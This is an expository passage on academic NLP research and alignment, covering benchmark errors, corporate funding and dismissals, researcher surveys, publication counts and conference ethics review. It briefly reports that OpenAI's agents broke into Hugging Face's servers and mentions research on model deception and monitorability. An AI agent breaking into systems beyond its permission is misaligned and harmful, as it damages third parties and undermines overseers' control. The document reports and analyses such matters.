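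Kirk and colleagues also found that no model could satisfy a majority. Even the model most popular among Americans would win only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so people did agree to some extent.

The participants all spoke English, and the team told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, so the ratings may not apply to other languages or longer conversations. The models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date. The disagreement between people probably remains, though a newer model that adapts to each user might satisfy more of them.

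The work took patience and money, but not much computing power. The 1,500 participants each earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total.

### Physicists check the physics

Universities also employ experts in almost every subject, and some tests of AI badly need them. In 2026 leading models still scored low on several physics tests, although physicists who used the models found them very capable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of them at Yale, had professors and graduate students check six of these tests in their own specialities.

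Many of the models' "mistakes" were correct answers. When asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, a model answered P/(3√6). This equals the official answer, √6P/18, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. Other questions had wrong official answers or left out a necessary assumption. In the three tests that drew on public sources, the physicists examined 152 supposed failures and attributed only four to the model.

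In four of the six tests, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This tends to inflate the corrected scores, because they would have missed any faulty question where the model's answer happened to be marked correct. The results for a test of condensed matter theory are more convincing. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61% to 87%.

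This research is about evaluation, not alignment, but supervisors need to know what a model can do to decide how closely to watch it. It also supports Bowman's warning about underclaiming.

### Where the NYU researchers went

Bowman now leads a research group at Anthropic on alignment and the welfare of AI models, according to MATS's *Sam Bowman*. Rein went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The group in New York continued, and in July 2026 it joined a network of outside safety researchers that Microsoft supports. NYU (2026) named He He, Mengye Ren and Bowman as its leaders, although Bowman is on leave and has written that he led it only until 2024. Microsoft gave the group $25,000 with no conditions on how to spend it.

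The group was never purely academic. Bowman already had a post at Anthropic when the debate paper appeared, and Rein was also affiliated with the AI company Cohere. A defender of the capacity objection could cite these ties, but the experiments needed students, volunteers, subject experts and access to models that anyone could pay to use, all of which universities can supply. Lack of capacity therefore excuses academics from some alignment research, but not from the kinds this group did.

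Bowman's move is harder to assess. A university contributes if the people it trains go on to make a company's models safer, but it loses someone who could supervise new researchers, and such people are scarce. What Bowman can publish about Anthropic's models now depends partly on Anthropic.

### Company money in universities

Researchers who stay at a university may depend on companies too. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). Tobacco companies had funded scientists for decades while evidence accumulated that smoking kills. The Abdallas argued that such funding helps an industry look responsible, influence universities' decisions and the questions scientists choose, and find academics useful to it.

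A study of computer scientists' funding at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) found that more than half of the tenure-track AI researchers whose funding could be traced had received some from large technology companies.

This shows that companies have the opportunity to influence research, but not that they have changed its conclusions. A better test would be to compare what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question. The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one respect, because AI has large benefits and cigarettes have almost none. But the comparison does not depend on the products being equally harmful, because a company that sells something mostly good still has reason to prefer that nobody study its faults.

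In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla, Karen Fort and others measured the presence of companies in NLP, using the affiliations listed on 78,187 papers and the CVs of 701 authors. Industry's presence had been fairly steady since the early 1990s, then grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of the papers, and companies also supported academics through grants and internships.

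Many of these authors have contributed good research that anyone can use, and their presence does not amount to control. Even so, a doctoral student who hopes to work for one of a few companies has a reason to avoid annoying them. Bird makes a similar point about students who want to be employable, in arguing against company sponsorship of the ACL's conferences.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

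Inside a company, a manager can object to a paper before anyone outside has read it. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington about the risks of large language models. It discussed the energy used in training, text collections too big for anyone to check, and readers' tendency to see understanding in fluent text. The authors called these models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning.

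Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Gebru made requests of her own, including one for an explanation of the decision, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had sent it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the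 company. The paper appeared at a conference the next month.

Dean may have been right that the paper omitted relevant research, but the usual remedy is to ask the authors to add it. Whether or not Gebru resigned, Google had a conflict of interest because it was judging a paper that criticized a technology it was developing and using in its own products. Bender, whose job did not depend on Google, later became president of the ACL.

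### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A similar dispute arose in October 2026, this time over alignment. OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gave both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had done.

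The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

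Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that works with dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules, and a safety researcher can break them, but a company could also use such rules to get rid of a critic. If OpenAI wants people to believe its account, it could let someone independent examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

### Scrutiny from outside and knowledge inside

Scrutinizing the companies' work may be the most important duty that outside researchers owe the public. Companies employ plenty of people who can improve a model, but few of them can publish an embarrassing finding about their employer without risking their jobs. A professor with a permanent post can publish such a finding about a company without that risk.

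The reply is that the best-informed work takes place inside companies, where researchers see models before release, know how they were trained, and can find out how millions of people use them. Hsu and Arnesen needed such information to compare models' behaviour in OpenAI's tests with their behaviour in real use. An outsider without it may waste a year on a fault that the company has already fixed, or overlook a more important one.

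A company knows far more about its medical chatbot than any outsider does. This is a good reason to want able people inside companies, but it does not make the company's own account the most believable. A university team could test the chatbot with speakers of African American Language and publish the results whether or not the company likes them.

However, outside scrutiny often depends on people inside the company. METR could publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had invited it to investigate, and a company can withdraw an invitation. This is why the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Academics can test released models without permission, but other scrutiny requires either a company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

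"Above all" is therefore too strong for the field as a whole. Some outsiders will do more good by inventing a method that companies can adopt, as the debate researchers tried to do. But outsiders with expertise in evaluation have a special reason to check companies' claims, because their independence matters most there. Company researchers have a corresponding duty to report what outsiders cannot see, as far as they can.

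### The people who pay for alignment

Money for alignment research also comes from funders with their own interests and opinions. The Alignment Project had £27 million available when it announced its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are also backers. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI argued that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is true, and it is generous of a company to pay for such teams, but some of them will study the products of the companies that fund them.

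Funders without products may still have a stake in what researchers conclude. Open Philanthropy supported both the NYU group and PRISM partly because it took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. A researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible might reasonably worry about getting the next grant. Governments want safe AI, but they also want AI companies to invest in their countries.

Research with industry support can still be worthwhile. PRISM disclosed money from Meta, Microsoft and Open Philanthropy, as well as free access or credits from OpenAI and others. It nevertheless reported that OpenAI's models did significantly worse with its participants than in a popular public ranking. One such result does not prove that funding never matters, but the disclosure let readers compare the list of funders with the findings. Researchers can further protect their independence by taking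 money from funders with different interests, and by getting a written agreement before the work begins that no funder can block publication.

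## What researchers believe and what they publish

People who write position papers and give keynotes may not share their colleagues' views. To find out what the rest of the field thought, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with 32 disputed statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They called the survey the NLP Community Metasurvey because they also asked each respondent to guess how many others would agree.

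They took the idea from surveys of philosophers. Researchers often act on what they assume their colleagues believe, and a wrong assumption can be harmful. A doctoral student may avoid a topic because she thinks reviewers would dismiss it, even though most of them would welcome it.

### Who answered

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could say that a question was badly posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer. The published percentages count "agree" and "weakly agree" together and leave out people who did not take a side. These were fewer than a fifth of respondents on any question.

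Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two ACL papers in the previous three years, and the results cover only them. The ACL's archive listed 6,323 people who met this condition, so about 5% of the target group took part. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Respondents volunteered after seeing an advertisement or getting an invitation, so the sample was not random. Twitter brought in 37% of respondents. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. This regional imbalance could affect the results on advanced AI because views differed by region. Of the American respondents, 61% thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% of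 Europeans.

Bowman was one of the survey's eleven authors, who chose the statements by voting on a longer list. A group with no interest in alignment might have chosen or worded some of them differently.

### Views on risk, misuse and regulation

In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 58% of respondents agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but Michael and colleagues left the term undefined so that respondents would use the meaning they preferred. Because the statement is about the field's priorities, someone could agree with it and still think that other people should do the work.

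Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme, so the figure probably understates how many were seriously worried. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, saying that people choose the data, the design and how it is used.

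Despite these worries, 89% of respondents said NLP research had done more good than harm, and 87% expected this to continue. Nearly a quarter (23%) expected NLP to do good on balance and also found a catastrophe plausible. These views are compatible, because someone can expect a good outcome and still think a disastrous one is possible.

In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Michael and colleagues compared this result with a clause of the ACL's code that only asks members to consider whether people will use their work responsibly, so a researcher could follow the clause and still be among the 41% who disagreed. More respondents (74%) agreed that ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress, and only a quarter thought that better data and more accurate models could solve the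 main ethical problems.

In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 74% of respondents thought private firms had too much influence over the field, and 88% thought it focused too much on benchmark scores. Yet only 41% wanted governments to regulate NLP systems. Michael and colleagues meant any regulation at all, though some respondents asked whether the statement covered research or only products. If nearly everyone took a side on both corporate influence and regulation, at least a third of respondents must have thought companies had too much influence and also opposed regulation. People who hold both views have to rely heavily on researchers to restrain themselves, or on public pressure.

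### Differences between groups

Women were more likely than men to object to releasing easily misused systems (74% against 53%) and to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (78% against 51%). Among women, 46% agreed with the catastrophe statement, as did 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups may expect to suffer most from powerful AI because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. If it is right, fear of a future catastrophe and anger about present discrimination may often both come from the experience of being harmed by technology.

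Academics were much more likely than people in industry to think that companies had too much influence (82% compared with 58%). Academics made up 73% of the sample, which raised the overall figure. But even if half of all NLP researchers worked in industry, agreement would still be 70% at these rates.

Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tended to go together. People concerned about AGI tended to disapprove of easily misused systems and worry about carbon emissions, but this pattern explained only 5.5% of the variation in answers, so it is a poor guide to any one person's views. A stronger pattern, which explained 11.7%, separated people who thought language models could understand language from those who thought the field put too much effort into making models larger. Neither pattern fits the familiar division between a safety camp that ignores present harms and an ethics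 camp that ignores future ones.

### How well researchers knew their colleagues

Respondents guessed the level of agreement in bands of 20 percentage points, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of those bands.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy would solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
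| Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | 59% | 57% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as sociolinguistics | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Some of these errors may arise because a person with no idea what colleagues think will probably choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. This could account for much of the error about benchmarks. It cannot explain the guesses about research on models that give reasons for their decisions, where half of the respondents thought most of the research was on the wrong track but the average guess was 36%.

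Misjudgments like these can keep a field doing work that most of its members doubt. If 88% of researchers dislike the focus on benchmarks but each thinks a third of colleagues approve of it, a cautious author will add another leaderboard result to satisfy a reviewer who may not value it either. The same mistake could discourage the collaboration with sociolinguists that studies of dialect bias need.

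Misjudging colleagues' views is a poor explanation for neglect of misuse or AGI, because respondents guessed those views fairly accurately on both topics. They knew that AGI divided the field almost evenly. Michael and colleagues sensibly concluded that authors should not write as if the debate were settled.

### Why 36% and 3% can both be right

For a newer and much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, including papers on language. They analysed answers from 4,260 of them, about 4%. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named an existential risk, such as human extinction. Because the question asked for only one worry, this figure leaves out anyone who fears a catastrophe but worries more about something else.

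The two surveys used different questions. The first measured how many researchers consider an AI catastrophe plausible (36%), and the second measured how many name it as their single greatest worry (3%). The same 100 researchers could give both results if 33 of the 36 who consider a catastrophe plausible worried more about something more likely or immediate, such as fraud, unemployment or false news.

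The surveys also covered different people at different times. Michael and colleagues surveyed recent ACL authors in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers of all kinds, a quarter of them in the United States, in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Comparing the figures therefore cannot show whether researchers became more or less worried.

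The way O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers also matters. They read them by hand and gave each one up to three labels.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
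| People losing control over their lives or a sense of purpose | 1.0% |

Alignment is separate from existential risk in this list, although many alignment researchers do their work because they fear a catastrophe. The shares for those two labels and the last two in the table add up to 10.4%, though the combined share is somewhat lower if some answers had more than one of the four labels. That is close to the share for malicious use, the most common worry.

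Only 4.5% named bias as their greatest worry, but nearly everyone in the same survey agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Respondents who named another worry therefore don't necessarily think discrimination is unimportant. The same caution applies to the 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". They want policymakers and researchers to work instead on harms that already concern the public. The survey shows that people who put extinction first cannot claim to speak for most AI researchers. But counting how many researchers worry about a risk does not measure how dangerous it is, and a question that allows only one answer tends to hide risks that respondents consider unlikely but terrible. The case for prioritizing present harms needs evidence about the harms themselves.

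Two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. But they may have disagreed about who those people are. An engineer who built a chatbot clearly counts, but it is less clear whether someone who published a training method the engineer used does too.

As in the earlier survey, answers differed by gender and employer. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% versus 4%). Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Company researchers may know the systems better, or they may have absorbed their employers' view, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

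Later surveys of NLP researchers have dealt with other subjects. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) reports the views of 138 researchers and practitioners on whether studying how models work internally has helped the field. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) covers what researchers mean by "intelligence". The best figures on how NLP researchers see their responsibilities are therefore more than four years old. They predate AI agents that can do a day's programming, and these agents may have made some researchers more worried and others more hopeful.

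### Counting the papers

Publications show what researchers spent time on, regardless of what they said in surveys. According to *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), ethics became a listed topic at the ACL's EMNLP conference in 2018 and at the ACL's annual meeting in 2020. By 2026, the annual meeting had one track for ethics and another for the safety and alignment of large language models.

The number of papers these tracks attracted is hard to find. In their messages in the proceedings, the chairs of ACL (2026) reported 12,148 submissions in all but gave no figures for ethics or alignment. The only subject they gave a figure for was that year's special theme, explaining how NLP models work. It drew 124 submissions, of which 29 reached the main conference and 27 went into Findings, a companion publication for papers that narrowly miss the main conference.

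Even with those figures, a track's growth could mislead, because total submissions also grew. The 2025 meeting received just over 8,300 submissions, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), so the total rose by about 46% in a year. A track that grew from 200 submissions to 290 would have received a slightly smaller share of that total than the year before.

The most detailed count over time, *Whose Safety?* (Silva with Serena Oduro, 2026), covers AI research more widely. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. They came from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on NLP and three on ethics and society.

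| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Safety papers, including alignment | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

Most of the growth in safety research came late, when its share of papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share also rose slightly. These figures do not support the fear that safety research would displace ethics research at the conferences, though ethics research might have grown faster without the competition.

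NLP supplied 21% of these papers, but Silva did not publish a separate yearly series for it. Data from Roytburg and Miller suggest that roughly 4% of NLP papers over the whole period were about safety or ethics. They collected about 52,600 papers from NLP conferences and associated workshops, and about a third of the 6,442 papers they classed as safety or ethics came from those venues. Dönmez and Falenska found 497 papers about alignment, only 1.3% of the abstracts they searched, but their method will have missed some.

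### What counts as a safety paper

Silva counted 69 more safety papers than ethics papers from 2025. Whether safety overtook ethics depends on how one classifies interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Silva counted most of it as safety, even when the researchers studied toy models, and it made up 35% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Many people study interpretability out of curiosity, or to make models work better. If only 70 of the safety papers from 2025 belonged elsewhere, ethics would still be ahead.

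Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety than Silva did, one that included making models robust to unusual data. They found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, while Silva found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers over a similar period. The two studies also covered somewhat different conferences. Quoting a count without its definition can make either field look neglected.

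Silva's breakdown also shows that little of this work deals with the dangers Bowman described. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, deliberate attacks on models to find their faults, or training models to behave as intended. Only 113 were about supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Another 28, or 0.04% of all the papers in the study, dealt with deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risks, or keeping control of a model that may be working against its users.

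It would be unfair to conclude from the gap between that 0.04% and the 36% who found an AI catastrophe plausible that researchers don't act on their beliefs. Silva left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of this research appears. Research on training and interpretability may also reduce the risk of a catastrophe without mentioning it. And a researcher who thinks a danger is real may have good reason to leave it to someone better qualified. Still, most people who look through a conference's proceedings for work on catastrophic risk will find very little.

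Only 11% of the AI safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. About 1% of the safety papers reported studies with human participants. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva argues that AI safety does not aim to protect everyone, and that researchers treat a harm as a catastrophe or as bias depending on who is harmed.

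The definitions produced part of this gap. Silva's rules put most studies of social bias in language models under ethics, so the tests of reward models on African American Language would probably have counted as ethics papers, even though reward models are a basic tool of alignment. Silva acknowledged the problem and added a check that did not depend on the classification. Of 254 papers in which race was a main topic, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. This is good evidence that researchers rarely connect the two subjects, but weaker evidence about their motives, since someone who studies how to stop a model from lying may hope to protect everyone who uses it.

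NLP did better than machine learning here. Its conferences published 85 of the 254 papers on race. The machine-learning conferences published 30, although they accepted more than three times as many papers overall, so the share of papers on race was about ten times higher in NLP.

### What a track label can show

Authors use a conference's tracks to decide where to send a paper, and organisers use them to find reviewers who know the subject. When the ACL lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" beside phonology and translation, a student can submit such work with less fear that a reviewer will call it out of scope. The organisers must also expect enough submissions to justify a track. Adding a track does give the subject recognition, but it takes little effort and obliges nobody to write a paper.

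Organisers can make a track more informative by having reviewers check that papers fit it. For its 2026 special track on alignment, AAAI asked reviewers to judge whether each paper addressed a central problem in making AI systems safe and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research. Authors had to choose between this track and the main one, and could not transfer papers afterwards. AAAI's stated goal was to put alignment on the same level as research on making AI more capable. Papers accepted under such rules have been judged relevant to alignment, whereas the ACL's list gives only the name of the track.

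Readers also can't learn much from a label about why someone did the research. Suppose the email team trains its classifier to block abusive messages. The team could submit a paper on this work under safety, ethics or NLP applications, and would sensibly choose the track whose reviewers seemed most likely to accept it. Good alignment research may appear under interpretability or evaluation, and a paper in the safety track may mainly describe a way to make a model more useful.

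Titles are also an unreliable guide to which papers bear on alignment or ethics. One short paper at the 2026 meeting is about aligning models with people's preferences, another uses preferences to improve computer-generated speech, and a third examines how mentions of sexual orientation or religion distort a model's accuracy on medical questions. Searching the titles for "alignment" would find only the first, though the third might matter most to a patient.

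Returning to a subject is better evidence of commitment. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers, and 78% of them had only one such paper between 2020 and 2025. Many of these were probably students who had published little on anything, and those who started in 2025 had little time to publish a second. We would need the same figure for people who write papers on translation or speech recognition to judge whether 78% is high.

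## Ethics review, checklists and ethics statements at conferences

Most ACL conferences now ask authors in every track about ethics before accepting their papers. EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to refer to the code of ethics in its call for papers. Since then, organisers have added a checklist for authors, extra space for an ethics statement, and a separate ethics review for papers that seem to need one.

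### One paper's path through the process

Suppose the email team submits its paper to ARR and plans to publish all 5,000 emails. A few still contain customers' home addresses, and the annotators earned one cent a label, or $1.80 an hour.

The team first fills in ARR's responsible-research checklist, which the chairs of NAACL 2022 developed. The chairs took much of it from earlier checklists, including a dataset checklist that Rogers, Baldwin and Leins proposed in *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021). The questions cover limitations and risks, data and software, experiments, human participants, and the use of AI assistants. The team answers "yes" and gives the section of the paper with the information, or "no" and gives a reason.

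| Question, shortened | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Did you describe the limitations of your work? | Yes, section 7 |
| Did you discuss any potential risks? | No. The program only sorts emails. |
| Did you check the data for anything that identifies people? | Yes, section 3. We removed names automatically. |
| Did you report how you recruited and paid annotators, and discuss whether the pay was adequate? | Yes, section 3. One cent a label. |
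| Did an ethics board approve the data collection? | No. Our university does not require it. |
| Did you use AI assistants? | Yes, section 9. To correct grammar. |

ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" answer on its checklist if the authors justify it, and does not treat it as grounds for rejection. It rejects a submission without review only if the authors systematically leave out both the section numbers and the reasons.

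A reviewer, or the action editor who manages the paper's reviews, may then flag it for ethics review. They have to explain why, but Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that a "huge majority" of flags came with no explanation or with an entry such as "N/A". They also listed things that do not justify a flag on their own: a missing ethics section, human annotators, a sensitive topic, a field such as medicine, or ethics as the paper's subject. Writing only "uses paid annotators" is therefore not enough. The ethics chairs need a specific concern to investigate, such as an example in the appendix that shows a customer's address, or annotators who earned $1.80 an hour.

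The chairs dismiss false alarms and assign each remaining paper to an ethics reviewer. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* advise choosing someone from a different country than the authors, because governments and employers may pressure reviewers.

The ethics reviewer can recommend accepting the paper as is, accepting it conditionally, or rejecting it on ethical grounds. Conditional acceptance seems right for the email paper. The team would have to remove the addresses, explain how it set the pay, and discuss what happens when the program misreads a complaint from a second-language writer. Under ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for the 2021 meeting, the ethics committee checked the final version of such papers, and the conference rejected any that had not met the conditions.

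Some faults cannot be fixed at this stage. If the team had obtained the emails by deceiving the shop, adding a paragraph to the paper would not fix that. The NAACL ethics chairs made the same point about data that violates people's privacy. In the shop case, the ethics reviewer could recommend rejection, but the conference's program chairs make the final decision.

### What ethics reviewers may judge

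Ethics reviewers look for "substantial" ethical issues, which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines as those that increase the risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field's research. The issue may concern the method, the data, the treatment of annotators, possible uses of the work, or dishonesty such as plagiarism. The reviewer should connect each issue to a clause of the ACL's code and suggest how the authors could address it.

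ARR tells ethics reviewers to leave equations, experimental design, grammar and writing style to the ordinary reviewers. It also asks them not to apply national laws, since the authors may live in other countries. In one of its examples of a bad review, the reviewer complains that annotators earned less than £8.91 an hour, then the UK minimum wage. The reviewer should have asked whether they earned at least a living wage where they lived. In another, the reviewer predicts biased medical diagnoses without citing the code or proposing a remedy.

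One of ARR's examples of a good review concerns a program that could reveal people's sexual orientation. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data and code.

A third example of a bad review is less convincing. The reviewer objects that a country's schools are using a model that is right only 60% of the time, and wants the authors to withdraw it or have a person check its decisions. ARR answers that 60% may be the best anyone has achieved. That is a good reason to publish the paper, but it does not reduce the harm to pupils who get the wrong mark.

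Because the test refers to current norms, it is also lenient towards common faults. If most teams paid $1.80 an hour, the email team's wages would be within the norms. Norms change, and by 2021 the NAACL ethics chairs considered it "fairly settled" that fair pay for crowd workers is important. But reviewers who follow the test literally can only enforce such a change after most of the field has accepted it.

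### What the conferences recorded

The ACL's Ethics Committee publishes a table, *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, that conference ethics chairs fill in. It lists 17 conferences up to EACL 2026, but seven rows contain no figures. The other ten are below, with the number of submissions where known.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
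|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 (1,967 submissions) | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | no entry |
| ACL 2025 (about 8,300 submissions) | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

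Several rows need correction or caution. The EMNLP 2021 row lists more conditional acceptances than reviewed papers, which is possible only if the chairs set conditions for papers that got no full review. They may have done so, since the chairs of ACL 2021 used standard wording for 110 papers with common problems.

EMNLP 2023 lists two rejections, but the chairs said that no paper was ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. They also reported 13 papers with no ethical issues and 13 that authors withdrew or the conference rejected without full review. These 26 papers, the 55 conditional acceptances and the two rejections add up to exactly 83, so the two rejections were probably recommendations that never took effect.

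The figures for NAACL 2021 are also recommendations. The program chairs reported in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) that they accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually published six of them. The zero for ACL 2021 leaves out two papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, because the conference had already rejected them on technical grounds. The ethics chair of EACL 2026 was unsure about its conditional acceptances because the chair heard that there were none only after authors had received their decisions.

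Taken at face value, the figures show that the nine conferences with an entry for rejections rejected 26 of the 1,682 flagged papers (1.5%) on ethical grounds. ACL 2025 rejected about one submission in 830 on these grounds. EMNLP 2020 rejected a much larger share of its flagged papers, six of 15, but it appointed its ethics chairs only after ordinary reviewing had ended, so they probably saw only the most troubling cases.

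These figures are evidence against the fear that ethics committees are censoring the field. They do not show that its research is almost free of ethical problems, since reviewers may miss problems or judge them leniently, and some authors may not submit work they expect a conference to reject. The NAACL ethics chairs mainly wanted the process to teach rather than punish, so they arranged ethics reviews even for papers that were likely to be rejected on technical grounds.

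### What authors write about ethics

Authors can discuss the ethics of their work in a separate section, which does not count towards the page limit. *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022) found such a section in 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021 (15.7%). The next year, 141 of 604 long papers had one (23.3%).

Benotti and Blackburn read all 90 ethics sections from 2021 and noted what each one mentioned, without judging its quality. Of the sections, 74% mentioned benefits, 52% possible harms, and 23% harms to vulnerable groups. The other 20% mentioned none of these. The researchers call most of those disclaimers, such as statements that the work carried no risk or that the crowd workers were paid fairly.

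| | With ethics review | Without ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 46 lines | 26 lines |
| Discussed benefits | 78% | 72% |
| Discussed harms | 69% | 43% |
| Discussed harms to vulnerable groups | 38% | 12% |

Benotti and Blackburn suggest that ethics review may help researchers think more deeply. Comparing flagged papers with others cannot settle this, because flagged papers presumably had more harms to discuss, and the conference could make a fuller discussion a condition of acceptance. A better test would compare the same papers before and after review.

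Some authors used their ethics statements well. One team that had criticised bias tests admitted that its paper might discourage people from testing their models at all. This risk is specific to the paper, and it gives readers a reason to use the criticism carefully.

A later and larger study had less encouraging results. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from the ACL's archive. Most were disclaimers, and more than a third named no ethical issue. Some researchers may have had nothing to report. Someone who has compared two theories of Finnish vowels, for example, can honestly write that nobody is at risk, which is better than inventing a danger. But when disclaimers are the norm, readers cannot tell whether an author has looked for problems or copied a sentence from a previous paper.

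### Approval from ethics boards

Many universities have a board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, that examines research on people before it begins. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched the ACL's archive for phrases such as "ethics committee" and "review board". They checked the 210 matching papers published up to 2019 by hand and found that about 94% had obtained approval.

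Santy and colleagues found that fewer than 0.8% of NLP papers since 2006, and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016, reported seeking approval from an ethics board. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35% of papers mentioned such approval. The comparison makes NLP look worse than it is, since most CHI papers include a study with users, while many NLP papers involve no participants. Some NLP authors may have had approval without mentioning it, though Santy and colleagues thought this unlikely.

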